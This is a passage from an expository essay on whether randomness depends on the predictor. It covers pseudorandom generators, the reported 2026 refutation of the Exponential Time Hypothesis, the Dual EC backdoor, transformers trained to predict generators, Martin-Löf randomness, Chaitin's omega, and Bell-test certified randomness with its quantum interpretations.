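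Shen points out that a deterministic world full of disorderly coin tosses need not have begun in an enormously complicated state. If the world as a whole works like a pseudorandom generator, its laws could be simple and a few thousand bits could describe its initial state. Every record of a million tosses that anyone will ever make would then have a description much shorter than itself, but observers with limited computing power would never find that description. Gzip would also fail to compress the records, because compressing a file with gzip is a fast test of randomness.

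This is stronger than Ter Danielyan's argument from generators that pass every known test, because it covers fast tests that nobody has invented yet. Observers like us could not use any record of coin tosses to rule out living in such a world. But this gives us no reason to think that we do live in one, since nobody has shown that the mechanics of a coin toss amounts to a pseudorandom generator.

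### One-way functions and the events of October 2026

Shen's argument depends on the unproven assumption that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, meaning that every fast program fails to reverse it on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, because nobody has published a fast method for recovering the primes from the product on an ordinary computer. A secure generator is itself one-way, since running it is easy and recovering the seed is hard, and cryptographers have shown how to build a secure generator from any one-way function.

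If one-way functions exist, then P ≠ NP, which means some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Anyone can check a proposed seed by running the generator and comparing the outputs. If P equaled NP, finding the seed would be easy too, and no generator would be secure. But P could differ from NP even if there were no one-way functions, because the hard problems might be hard only in rare cases.

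In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow illustrates P versus NP with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying them all. As of December 3, 2026, P versus NP was still open, and Fortnow did not expect AI to settle it soon.

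A stronger assumption had fallen a few weeks earlier. The problem 3-SAT gives a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables. Each condition names three variables with a value for each, and holds if at least one of them takes its named value. The task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold at once. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a refutation with a computer-checked proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the running time of its algorithm is a power of the input's size multiplied by

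2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The O hides a constant factor. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another computer-checked refutation. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on October 16 without human input, after writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text).

The refutation removes the support for many results that assumed the hypothesis, including the result that finding the largest group of mutual friends among n people takes time exponential in n. It also means that codebreakers could in theory recover some seeds faster than by trying them all, but only for very simple generators, where checking a seed takes barely more steps than the seed has bits.

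But pseudorandomness does not depend on the hypothesis. It requires only that recovering the seed take longer than any fixed power of the seed's length, and the new running time is still much longer than that. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent drops to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77.

OpenAI's algorithm has no practical effect. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it stops being an exhaustive search only for inputs with at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods already used for such problems.

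### Dual EC and the value of one number

Digits can also look random to an observer who lacks a secret rather than computing power. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended a generator called Dual EC. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding a point to itself s times is quick, even for enormous s, but nobody knows a practical way to recover s from the result. The standard gave two points, P and Q, without explaining how they were chosen.

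At each step the generator holds a secret number s. It computes the point sQ, drops the first 16 bits of that point's horizontal coordinate and outputs the rest. It then computes the point sP, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number.

In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have arranged them so that P = dQ for some number d that they kept to themselves. From the point sQ, that person could compute

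d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

and so learn the generator's next secret number and everything it would output from then on. The 16 missing bits leave at most 65,536 candidates for sQ, and the next output shows which is right.

A toy version replaces points on a curve with powers of whole numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Let Q be 5 and d be 7. Then P is 5^7, which leaves a remainder of 17. If the secret number is 9, the generator outputs 5^9, which gives 11, and its next secret number is 17^9, which gives 7. An outsider sees only the 11. An insider who knows d can calculate 11^7, which also gives 7. Anyone could find d by trial and error here, but nobody knows how to find it on the real curve.

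In 2013 *The New York Times* reported that memos leaked by Edward Snowden suggested the US National Security Agency had put a back door in Dual EC. NIST withdrew its recommendation in 2014. Nobody has shown publicly that anyone holds d.

Outsiders had noticed a slight bias in Dual EC's bits, but it was far too small to let them predict the output usefully. An insider with an ordinary computer could predict all later output with certainty after seeing about 30 bytes, plus a few more to eliminate wrong candidates. The insider's existence would not improve the best predictions available to everyone else, so it would be odd to say that it makes the output nonrandom for them, as Eagle's appeal to a community of predictors seems to imply.

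### Transformers that learn generators

In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of neural network that underlies language models, to predict the output of linear congruential generators, rather than doing the algebra themselves. Each test sequence used a multiplier and an increment that did not appear in training, so the transformer had to infer the rule from the sequence itself.

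When the modulus was always 2,048, a one-layer transformer was enough. A two-layer transformer with an internal width of 1,024 reached 100% accuracy for moduli up to 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. The amount of generator output it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of the modulus. A harder task, in which the modulus was also new, required at least three layers. A six-layer transformer generalized to new moduli as large as 65,536.

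The researchers also worked out much of the method the networks had learned. When the modulus is a power of 2, the last binary digit repeats every 2 steps, the last two every 4, the last three every 8, and so on. The transformer looked back by the largest power of 2 that fitted into the sequence so far, copied the digits that had to repeat, and worked out the rest. This method makes fuller use of the pattern in the last digits of 7, 64, 61, 98 and 75.

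Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained transformers to predict the output of permuted congruential generators. These generators update a hidden number with a linear congruential rule, then scramble it and output only part of the result. With a 16-bit hidden number and 8-bit outputs, a blind guess is right once in 256 times. Transformers trained on one type of generator were almost always right after seeing 128 outputs, and a single transformer trained on several types passed 90% accuracy after 512 outputs. For a simpler generator that output one bit of the hidden number at a time, accuracy reached 95% by the 256th bit, compared with 50% for guessing.

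The largest network had 52 million parameters and handled hidden numbers of 22 bits. To be right more than 90% of the time, it needed a number of outputs equal to about half the square root of the modulus, or 1,024 at that size. Training on the larger generators succeeded only if the transformer had first been trained on smaller ones.

The default generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library, belongs to the same family but has a 128-bit hidden number. If the trend continued, a transformer would need about 9 quintillion outputs to predict it. But in 2020 Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues published an attack that recovers the hidden number from 64 outputs. The attack requires knowing the multiplier and up to 20,000 hours of processor time. NumPy's output is therefore predictable to an attacker who knows the multiplier, but it would probably look random to a transformer that had to learn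 the rule from examples.

*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) tested the Mersenne Twister, another common generator, using sequences of 8-bit and 12-bit numbers, and reports accuracies of 70% to 80%. Algebra does better here too, since anyone who sees 624 consecutive full outputs can calculate the rest exactly.

None of these generators was designed to be secure. Tao and Barkeshli leave for future work the question of whether transformers can make any progress in predicting cryptographic ones.

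### Structure and randomness under a time limit

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* makes its split between structure and random information exact. An observer with a time limit T can use any program P that assigns a probability to every possible string X within the limit. The best program is the one that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits. The other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can find, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, which measures what remains random.

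Suppose a source picks a 32-bit seed at random and feeds it to a linear congruential generator with known constants a and c, which produces a million bits. For an observer with enough time to run the generator, the epiplexity is the length of the short program that contains the rule, and the entropy is the 32 bits of the seed. An observer with too little time to do the multiplications can do no better than give every string the same probability, so they find almost no structure and the entropy is a million bits.

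With a secure pseudorandom generator, every fast observer is in the second position. If the output has n bits, its time-bounded entropy is within about 2 bits of n, apart from a negligible correction, and its epiplexity is close to constant. Its ordinary entropy, which has no time limit, is only the length of the seed. The gap between the two entropies is a natural measure of apparent randomness. For Shen's generator, the gap is nearly all of the 10 billion bits.

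### Defeating every computable predictor

With unlimited time, a program could predict all the sequences so far, by computing pi to any digit or trying every seed. Some sequences remain random even then.

In 1919 the mathematician Richard von Mises proposed that a sequence of coin tosses is random if no gambler can improve the odds by choosing which tosses to bet on. In 1940 Alonzo Church made this precise by requiring the gambler's rule to be computable. But in 1939 Jean Ville had already shown that for any list of such rules, there is a sequence in which 1s make up half of every selected subsequence in the long run, yet 0s never outnumber 1s at any point in the full sequence, which would almost never happen with a fair coin.

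In 1966, Per Martin-Löf gave a stricter definition, which requires a random sequence to pass every computable statistical test. Without the word "computable", no sequence would count as random, because every sequence y fails the test "differs from y", which a sequence of fair coin flips passes with probability 1.

There is an equivalent definition in terms of compression. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and stops. An infinite sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if and only if there is a constant c such that, for every n,

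K(first n bits) ≥ n − c

Changing the programming language shifts K by at most a constant, so it doesn't affect which sequences are random. Pi is far from random by this measure, because a short program that contains the number n can print its first n bits. By contrast, fewer than one string in a million has a program that is 20 or more bits shorter than itself, because there are not enough short programs.

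Another equivalent definition uses betting. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each bit at fair odds, dividing the money between 0 and 1 in proportion to a predictor's probabilities. If the predictor gave the first n bits the probability p, the gambler then has 2^n × p dollars. A sequence is random if no such gambler's winnings can grow without limit. A record of which coin tosses landed as they started is not random in this sense, because a gambler who used the slight same-side bias of tossed coins would double the money about once every 6,000 tosses.

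Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, proves that this condition is equivalent to Martin-Löf's. The proof covers every predictor whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even if the program cannot compute how close its approximations are. Leonid Levin had stated many of the same theorems earlier. Schubert also constructs a universal predictor of this kind, which does as well as any other on every sequence, up to a constant factor in the winnings. A sequence is therefore random for all of these predictors if and only if it is random for the universal one. This seems to be the closest mathematics comes to a sequence that is random for every observer.

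### Chaitin's omega

Martin-Löf's definition may suggest that only chance could produce such a sequence. But in 1975 Gregory Chaitin described a particular number whose binary digits are random in this sense, although mathematics fixes every one of them. Imagine feeding coin tosses to a computer as its program, with a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Some programs eventually stop, and the others run forever. Omega is the probability that the computer stops:

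Ω = sum of 2^(−length of x), over all programs x that stop

If the only programs that stopped were 0, 110 and 1110, omega would be 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16, or 0.1011 in binary. For a real computer the list is infinite, and no program can decide in every case which programs belong on it. (Alan Turing proved this in 1936.)

A halting oracle, an imaginary device that could always answer that question, would make omega easy to compute. To find the first digit, we write a program that runs all possible programs side by side, adds 2^(−length) to a total whenever one of them stops, and itself stops if the total exceeds 1/2. Then we ask the oracle whether this program stops. If it does, omega is more than 1/2 and the first digit is 1. Otherwise the digit is 0. We then repeat the procedure with 3/4 if the first digit was 1, or 1/4 if it was 0, and so on, getting one more digit from each question. In the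 toy example the answers for 1/2, 3/4 and 5/8 are yes, no and yes, which gives 101.

Calude explains in *Incompleteness, Complexity, Randomness and Beyond* that the first N digits of omega would also be enough to work out which programs of up to N bits stop. Someone who knew those digits could run all programs side by side, adding each program's share to a total when it stopped, until the total reached the number with those digits. Any program of N bits or fewer that was still running would never stop, because adding its share would make the total larger than omega. For one computer, researchers found all the programs of up to 84 bits that stop, and from these worked out 63 digits of omega. But provided that the standard axioms of mathematics prove no falsehoods about arithmetic, they can settle only finitely many digits, and for some computers they cannot settle even one.

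So omega is random for every computable predictor, but a predictor with a halting oracle can compute every digit. Allowing oracles would not eliminate unpredictability, because computers that use them have their own omega, which they cannot predict. Omega also shows that a sequence can be unpredictable in this strong sense without any physical chance.

No sequence is random for every mathematical function, because for any sequence there is a function that lists it, giving the first bit for 1, the second for 2 and so on. Even an infinite record of coin tosses has a function that "predicts" it without a mistake. But if we choose a list of predictors before tossing the coin, even an infinite one, almost every sequence of fair tosses will defeat them all. Calling a sequence random for every possible predictor therefore means little until we specify which predictors are possible.

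Eagle's notion of availability is one way to express this. A function that lists tomorrow's lottery numbers exists today, but it isn't available for prediction because nobody has a good reason to choose it over any other list. Eagle also denies that consulting a reliable oracle is genuine prediction, and finds it very plausible that people can compute no more than an ordinary computer can. On those assumptions, omega's unknown digits would be as random as anything can be.

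### Finite sequences

Eagle nevertheless rejects these mathematical definitions as an account of what scientists mean by "random". Martin-Löf's definition applies only to infinite sequences, and nobody has ever recorded one. A sequence that meets the definition can begin with any finite string, so every digit we ever observe could be a 1. A finite record also can't justify the claim that the full sequence is random, because a pseudorandom rule could always have produced the same record. No program can produce a random sequence or confirm that one is random, so the definition is little help to someone who has to assign patients to treatments randomly.

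Kolmogorov complexity applies to finite strings, but Eagle argues that it still gives the wrong answers. It cannot count a single toss as random, because one bit is too short to be complex. It also counts biased sequences as less random. A record of 1,000 tosses of the loaded coin that lands heads seven times in ten can be compressed to about 880 bits, yet each toss is as random, in Eagle's sense, as one of a fair coin.

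The complaint about bias can be answered, at least for infinite sequences, because Schubert shows that randomness can be defined relative to any computable probabilities. A record of the loaded coin is random relative to odds of 7 to 3 if no effective predictor does better in the long run than one that always gives heads a probability of 0.7. This doesn't help with a single toss, and finite records also face a limit on what can be proved. Chaitin proved that for any consistent system of axioms, there is a level of complexity that the system cannot prove any particular string exceeds. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, this level is often no more than a few thousand bits. Almost every string of a million bits has a complexity close to a million, but nobody will be able to prove this of any particular one.

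Eagle allows one possible exception to the claim that a finite record cannot establish this kind of randomness. Someone might rigorously demonstrate, based partly on facts about the process, that no deterministic system could have produced the results.

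## A photon measured in a Bell experiment

Physicists have come close to such a demonstration. When a photon, a particle of light, reaches a half-silvered mirror, quantum theory gives it a probability of 1/2 of passing through and 1/2 of bouncing off. The theory contains nothing that would distinguish the photons that pass from those that don't. Einstein concluded that it was incomplete. He thought the photons might differ beforehand, as coin tosses differ in speed and spin. A record of single photons cannot refute this because, as Jaynes pointed out, a hidden rule could produce any such record. But in 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test for hidden causes with pairs of particles.

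### Two photons and four settings

A source sends one photon of each pair to Alice and the other to Bob, at stations far apart. Each has a device that directs the photon to one of two detectors according to its polarization, the direction in which the light vibrates. They record +1 for one detector and −1 for the other. Just before the photons arrive, Alice turns her device to one of two angles, A₀ or A₁, and Bob turns his to B₀ or B₁.

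After many trials they compare notes. For each pair of settings they work out E, the average product of their two results, which is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree half the time and −1 if they never agree. They then calculate

S = E(A₀B₀) + E(A₀B₁) + E(A₁B₀) − E(A₁B₁)

Physicists call this the CHSH score, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who proposed it in 1969. To score highly, Alice and Bob must agree at the first three pairs of settings and disagree at the fourth.

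Suppose each photon has a predetermined result, +1 or −1, for each setting at which it might be measured. A pair then has four results, a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁, so there are 16 possible lists of results. Reversing all four signs never changes whether Alice's and Bob's results match, so we need to check only the eight lists in which a₀ is +1.

| a₀ | a₁ | b₀ | b₁ | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | 2 |
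| + | + | + | − | 2 |
| + | + | − | + | −2 |
| + | + | − | − | −2 |
| + | − | + | + | 2 |
| + | − | + | − | −2 |
| + | − | − | + | 2 |
| + | − | − | − | −2 |

No list scores more than 2, because S equals a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁), where one bracket is always zero and the other is 2 or −2. If the source sends a mixture of lists, the score is an average of 2s and −2s, so it still can't exceed 2. Each trial reveals only two of the four answers, but if the settings are independent of the lists, every pair of settings samples the same mixture. Del Santo and Gisin (2026), in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, point out that the limit holds even without determinism, when the photons carry only probabilities for their answers, provided that neither photon's probabilities depend on what happens at the other station.

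Quantum theory allows a higher score. For a suitably entangled pair, whose photons have a joint quantum state but no separate ones, Alice and Bob get the same result with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their devices. Suppose Alice uses 0° and 45°, and Bob uses 22.5° and −22.5°. The first three pairs of settings are 22.5° apart, so the results agree 85.4% of the time and E is 0.707. The fourth pair is 67.5° apart, so the results agree 14.6% of the time and E is −0.707. The score is therefore 4 × 0.707, or 2√2, about 2.83, the most that quantum theory permits.

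Experimenters have measured scores above 2 for decades. Since 2015 they have closed the main loopholes, such as the possibility that detectors selectively miss photons, or that a signal travelling at the speed of light carries one station's setting to the other in time to affect the result. Clauser shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work.

### How the score limits a guess

The photons therefore do not carry complete lists of answers. But someone else, Eve, might still know enough to guess Alice's results more than half the time. The score also limits how often Eve can guess correctly.

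The four settings form a ring, from A₁ to B₀ to A₀ to B₁ and back to A₁. Along the first three links the results usually agree, and along the last they usually disagree. At the highest quantum score, each link fails in 14.6% of trials. Suppose Eve's information gives +1 at A₁ a probability p. Bob's result at B₀ rarely differs from Alice's at A₁, so the probability of +1 at B₀ can differ from p by at most 0.146. The same holds for the next two steps. The last link reverses the result, so it returns us to A₁ with a probability close to 1 − p. But the probability there was p. These two numbers can therefore differ by no more than the four failure rates combined:

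2p − 1 ≤ 4 × 0.146

This gives p ≤ 0.793. For other scores, the same argument gives p ≤ 3/2 − S/4. If Eve's information varies from trial to trial, the limit applies to her average success rate.

The argument uses very little physics. It requires that, given what Eve knows, the probability of a result at one station not depend on the setting at the other. Pironio, Acín and colleagues (2009), in *Random Numbers Certified by Bell's Theorem*, also assumed that the particles obey quantum theory, and proved a tighter limit:

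p ≤ ½(1 + √(2 − S²/4))

| Score S | Eve's best guess, without assuming quantum theory | Eve's best guess, if quantum theory holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 | 87.5% | 83.1% |
| 2√2 | 79.3% | 50% |

At a score of 2, Eve may know every result, because the source could be sending lists she wrote. At 2√2, she can do no better than guess at random. This limit depends only on the score, so it holds however much computing power she has, and even if she built the apparatus.

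Once Bob has measured his own photon, he can guess Alice's result correctly 85.4% of the time if his device is set 22.5° from hers, and with certainty if both are set to the same angle. The limit applies only to predictors who don't know Bob's result, so Alice's result can be random for Eve but not for Bob.

### Random numbers with a guarantee

Pironio and colleagues tested their method on atoms rather than photons. They held two electrically charged ytterbium atoms in separate vacuum chambers about a meter apart, and recorded 3,016 entangled pairs in about a month. The two atoms' results agreed in 78.2%, 80.8% and 81.2% of trials at the first three pairs of settings and in 19.5% at the fourth, which gives a score of 2.414. If the results were predetermined, a score that high would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments.

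At exactly that score, Eve could correctly guess at most 87% of one atom's results. After allowing for the small sample, Pironio and colleagues certified 42 new random bits with 99% confidence. They had used about 6,000 random bits to choose the settings.

A public beacon in Boulder, Colorado, now uses this method to publish 512 random bits at a time, as Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues (2024) describe in *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*. The beacon sends entangled photons through optical fiber to two stations about 110 meters apart and completes 15 million trials in a minute. During its first 40 days it succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts, or about 186 times a day.

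The beacon needs 820 bits of unpredictability to distill 512 nearly perfect random bits. Collecting those 820 bits takes 11 seconds on average, at a rate of about one bit per 3,300 trials.

Kavuri and colleagues assume that no signal travels faster than light, that the choice of settings is independent of the devices, that the clocks and distances are accurate, and that the recording equipment is faithful and secure. Users of Dual EC had to trust whoever chose its two points, but here independent organizations keep linked records of every step, so an outsider can check for tampering. The guarantee covers only the time before publication, because the bits are no longer random to anyone who looks them up online.

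Choosing the settings already requires random numbers, but Kulikov, Storz and colleagues (2024) showed in *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* that these need not be perfectly random. They allowed for an adversary who, knowing all the earlier bits, could guess each new setting bit correctly up to 50.75% of the time. Using superconducting circuits 30 meters apart, they ran 1.34 billion trials in about nine hours and scored 2.271. From these trials they extracted 20,431,465 bits, with a probability of at most one in a trillion that the output was not uniformly random. No classical procedure can turn such a biased source into nearly perfect randomness.

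Other methods don't need separate stations. *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (2025) describes a protocol that uses a remote quantum computer, but its guarantee, unlike that of a Bell experiment, assumes limits on the adversary's computing power while the experiment is running.

### Hidden signals and independent settings

Light takes about 0.37 millionths of a second to cross the 110 meters between the Colorado stations. Each station records its result before light could carry information about the other's setting to it. A hidden influence could still link the results if it traveled faster than light. Del Santo and Gisin review experiments showing that such an influence would have to travel at least about 10,000 times as fast as light, under certain assumptions about the frame of reference in which it travels. They also explain a theorem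 that any such influence with a finite speed would, in some experiments with three or more stations, let people send messages faster than light. Nobody has yet tested this prediction in the laboratory. The theorem does not rule out influences that act instantly.

To be independent, the settings need only be random relative to the photons. They don't have to come from free will or physical chance. *From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* (2025) quotes Bell's remark that ordinary devices such as computers could supply settings "sufficiently free for the purpose at hand". Alice could even use the digits of pi, provided that nothing about the photons is correlated with those digits.

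According to Del Santo and Gisin, some versions of Bell's argument need only a little independence, but the argument fails with none. Physicists can avoid choosing settings by arranging three sources in a triangle and having each station always make one fixed measurement. They must then assume that the sources are independent of one another, which leaves a similar loophole.

### Could a better theory improve the odds?

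If Eve and the photons obey quantum theory, she can guess correctly at most 50% of the time at the highest score. Colbeck and Renner (2010), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, argued that no later theory could predict more unless it contradicted quantum theory's statistics or restricted the free choice of settings.

Their proof uses a longer ring. If Alice and Bob each have N settings, with neighboring angles closer together, the ring has 2N links. Each link fails with probability sin²(π/4N), so

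2p − 1 ≤ 2N sin²(π/4N)

With two settings each, this is the earlier limit of 79.3%. It falls to 56.2% with 10 settings and 50.6% with 100. Adding more settings brings it arbitrarily close to 50%, whatever kind of information Eve has. This rules out, for example, a theory that would let her predict three results in four where quantum theory lets her predict only half.

Colbeck and Renner then extended the proof to measurements with unequal odds. They split each result into many finer ones that are almost equally likely, and treated the measuring device as a quantum system entangled with whatever it measures. They concluded that

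Pr(result | setting and extra information) = Pr(result | setting)

for any system in a pure state, which is the most complete description that quantum theory can give. This has the same form as Eagle's definition of randomness, but with the quantum state already known and the extra information in place of the evidence. It therefore doesn't mean that every quantum event is random by Eagle's definition. A photon polarized at 30° to a filter passes with probability 3/4, and a photon at 60° passes with probability 1/4. If a source sends equal numbers of each, someone who knows a photon's polarization can forecast better than the base rate of one half, even if whether it passes is a matter of chance.

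Critics object most strongly to the proof's notion of free choice. Colbeck and Renner require Alice's setting to be uncorrelated with everything that light from her choice could not reach, including Bob's result and Eve's information taken together. Del Santo and Gisin explain that this excludes some theories that satisfy the ordinary version of free choice and never let people signal faster than light. Defenders reply that a free choice should be correlated only with things it could have caused, and that Bell used "free" in this sense.

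The critics seem right about the theorem's scope. A theory in which Bob's setting has a hidden influence on Alice's result violates Colbeck and Renner's assumption, even if Alice and Bob are free in the ordinary sense to choose whatever settings they like. The theorem also concerns only information that somebody could access. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) criticizes Colbeck and Renner for not distinguishing clearly between extensions that improve anyone's forecasts and those that add only unobservable facts. The step to unequal odds, which requires an assumption about how a deeper theory would represent the measuring process, is also disputed.

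Fankhauser (2023), in *Epistemic Boundaries and Quantum Uncertainty*, avoids some of these difficulties by asking what observers can tell each other. He imagines a third observer, Maggie, with a magic box that predicts Alice's results better than quantum theory does. If Maggie could reliably share the box's predictions, someone could use them to send signals faster than light. Fankhauser therefore concludes that no predictive advantage can be available to all observers, but that one observer might have an advantage she couldn't share, so Eagle's community of predictors would never learn of it.

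### Measurements without prior values

Another argument uses many possible measurements on one system, without distant stations, to show that their results can't all exist beforehand. David Mermin and Asher Peres found a simple version for two photons, with nine measurements arranged in a square of three rows and three columns. Each measurement gives +1 or −1. Physicists can carry out the three measurements in any row or column together. According to quantum theory, the product of the three results is always +1 for every row and for the first two columns, but −1 for the last column.

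No list of nine answers can satisfy these conditions. Multiplying the three row products gives +1, and multiplying the three column products gives −1, yet both are the product of the same nine numbers. So at least one answer either does not exist before the measurement or depends on which other measurements are made with it.

Calude and Svozil argue in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* that if a program could compute an endless series of quantum results, each result would have a definite value beforehand, which the theorem forbids. They conclude that no program could correctly predict infinitely many of the bits. The first step is doubtful, because a program might match the series by luck, as it might match a series of chancy coin tosses, even if the results had no prior values. Such a match has probability zero but is still possible. The theorem also doesn't exclude prior values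 that depend on the accompanying measurements.

### Bohmian mechanics

Bohmian mechanics, the best-developed deterministic alternative, has hidden facts of the kind these theorems leave open. Louis de Broglie proposed it in the 1920s, and David Bohm developed it in 1952. In this theory, every particle always has a definite position, and its motion is guided by its wave function, the mathematical object quantum theory uses to describe the particle. The square of the wave function's size, |ψ|², gives the probability of finding the particle at each place.

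In a simple model, an atom approaches a barrier that lets half of its wave through. The atom passes if it is in the front half of the wave and bounces off if it is in the back half. Someone who knew its position within the wave could predict the result. But a measurement accurate enough to distinguish front from back leaves the atom with a new, narrower wave, and its position within that wave is again unknown.

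Dürr, Goldstein and Zanghí argue in *Quantum Equilibrium and the Origin of Absolute Uncertainty* that no technology could avoid this. Whatever an observer knows about an atom must be physically recorded in the atom's surroundings, such as in a printout or the connections in a brain. They prove that, for typical starting arrangements of the universe, the atom's position is statistically independent of every particle in its surroundings once the wave function is given. An observer can therefore know nothing about the atom's present position beyond |ψ|². An observer can know more about its past position, since someone who sees the atom pass can infer that it was in the front half.

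The word "typical" matters because the limit may not always hold. *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019) argues that it holds only in a state of balance called quantum equilibrium, and that observers with access to matter outside that state could overcome it, though nobody has found any such matter.

Bohmian mechanics reproduces the high CHSH scores because a particle's motion can depend instantly on a distant setting. The same ignorance that prevents prediction prevents anyone from using this influence to send messages. Colbeck and Renner acknowledge that theories of this kind must violate their free-choice assumption. Bohmian mechanics is deterministic and predicts the same results, so their claim to have shown that the universe is not deterministic is too strong.

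### Many worlds

In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed that the wave function is complete and always evolves deterministically, even during a measurement. When Alice measures her photon, both results occur, leaving one branch of the world with an Alice who has seen +1 and another with an Alice who has seen −1. Bell's list of answers applies only if each measurement has a single result, so Everett's view avoids Bell's conclusion without hidden variables.

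An outsider who knew the wave function of the whole universe could predict everything that will ever happen. But the outsider couldn't tell Alice in advance which result she will see, because she will have a successor who sees each result. If she keeps her eyes shut after the measurement, she may know everything about the universe and still not know which of the two Alices she is. This is a different kind of ignorance, which philosophers call self-locating uncertainty.

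The main difficulty is to explain why quantum theory's probabilities should guide anyone's expectations. If a photon has a 3/4 chance of passing, both branches still exist, so it isn't obvious why Alice should expect one more than the other. David Deutsch and David Wallace argue that principles of rational choice require her to weight the branches as quantum theory does. Critics reply that these principles already assume the weights should matter to her.

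### Superdeterminism

Superdeterminists hold that the photons' answers are predetermined, but deny that the measurement settings are independent of those answers. As *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science* (2025) explains, they can then accept that neither the setting nor the result at one station affects the result at the other.

In the table of lists, each list that scores 2 meets the target at three pairs of settings and fails at one. If the lists were independent of the settings, the list sent would fail at the pair Alice and Bob chose in at least 25% of trials. Quantum theory predicts failure in only 14.6%. To match that, the source would have to send fewer lists that fail at the chosen pair.

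In 2018 physicists in the Canary Islands chose their measurement settings by the color of light that had left distant quasars at least 7.8 billion years earlier. If superdeterminism is correct, whatever correlates that light with the photons must have been in place before then. Critics call this a conspiracy and add that the same reasoning could discredit any experiment. For example, a skeptic could dismiss a drug trial by supposing that the coin tosses that assigned patients to treatments were correlated with how those patients would have fared anyway.

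*From statistical dependence to the space of possible superdeterministic theories* replies that superdeterminism need not rely on a finely tuned beginning of the universe. The correlations could instead be a statistical fluke, or the laws of nature could exclude certain combinations of settings and hidden properties. This answers the claim that every version must have the same structure, but it doesn't yet explain why we should expect the correlations in Bell experiments and still trust independence in drug trials. No one has used a superdeterministic theory to predict photon measurements better than quantum theory does, though this is logically possible.

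### QBism, and theories with real chance

Supporters of QBism, such as Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack, agree with Jaynes that probabilities are degrees of belief, but not that they measure ignorance of a hidden cause. In their view, there is no result for Alice to be ignorant of before she measures the photon. A quantum state expresses one person's degrees of belief about what that person will experience when they act on the world, and quantum theory's rule for calculating probabilities helps keep those beliefs consistent.

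QBism therefore makes probability relative to the observer without making the world deterministic. Critics ask why experimenters with different beliefs should all find scores near 2√2. QBists answer that the Born rule reflects something about the world, even though each probability is one person's degree of belief. They have not yet fully explained what the rule reflects.

Other physicists treat the chance as part of the world. In the theory of Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber, wave functions occasionally jump at random, and a large measuring device makes such a jump almost immediate. Even someone who knew the complete state of the world could only assign Alice's result a probability of 1/2. Dürr and colleagues object that this theory postulates randomness rather than explaining it. But if nature contains chance, some law may have to include it without a deeper explanation.

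A thought experiment by Eugene Wigner shows that the results themselves might be relative to an observer. A friend measures a photon in a sealed laboratory and sees one result, while Wigner, who is outside, describes the whole laboratory as a combination of both possible results. Del Santo and Gisin explain how Daniela Frauchiger and Renato Renner extended this thought experiment to derive a contradiction from three assumptions: that quantum theory applies to observers too, that different observers' conclusions are consistent, and that each measurement has only one result. Supporters of theories with random jumps reject the first assumption, QBists the second, and supporters of many worlds the third.

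### Predictors inside and outside the world

Under all these readings, people can predict nearly the same things in practice. A physicist who accepts Bohmian mechanics assigns the same probabilities to the possible results for Alice's photon as one who believes in real chance. Calude and Svozil similarly note that hidden-variable models have not helped observers who are part of the system. This is good evidence that the result is random for every embedded observer, meaning every predictor who belongs to the same world as the photon and does not know its partner's result. This conclusion depends on the measured scores and on the assumptions about signals and settings. Matter outside quantum equilibrium, or a successful superdeterministic theory, could overturn it.

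The evidence doesn't settle what Laplace's vast intelligence could foresee if it stood outside the world and knew its complete state. In Bohmian mechanics or a superdeterministic world, it would know which detector will click. In many worlds, it would know that both will click, in different branches. If nature contains real chance, the intelligence could only give each detector a probability of 1/2. A QBist would deny that anyone could have such a view of the world.

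The observer-relative view therefore still works as a definition, because "random" can mean random for some predictor. But Laplace's explanation, that an event seems random only because someone has not learned enough, has less support for the photon than for a coin. A better instrument would help someone predict a coin toss, but we have good reason to think that no instrument would help predict the photon's path, even if that path is already fixed.

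## A predictor facing an agent that does the opposite

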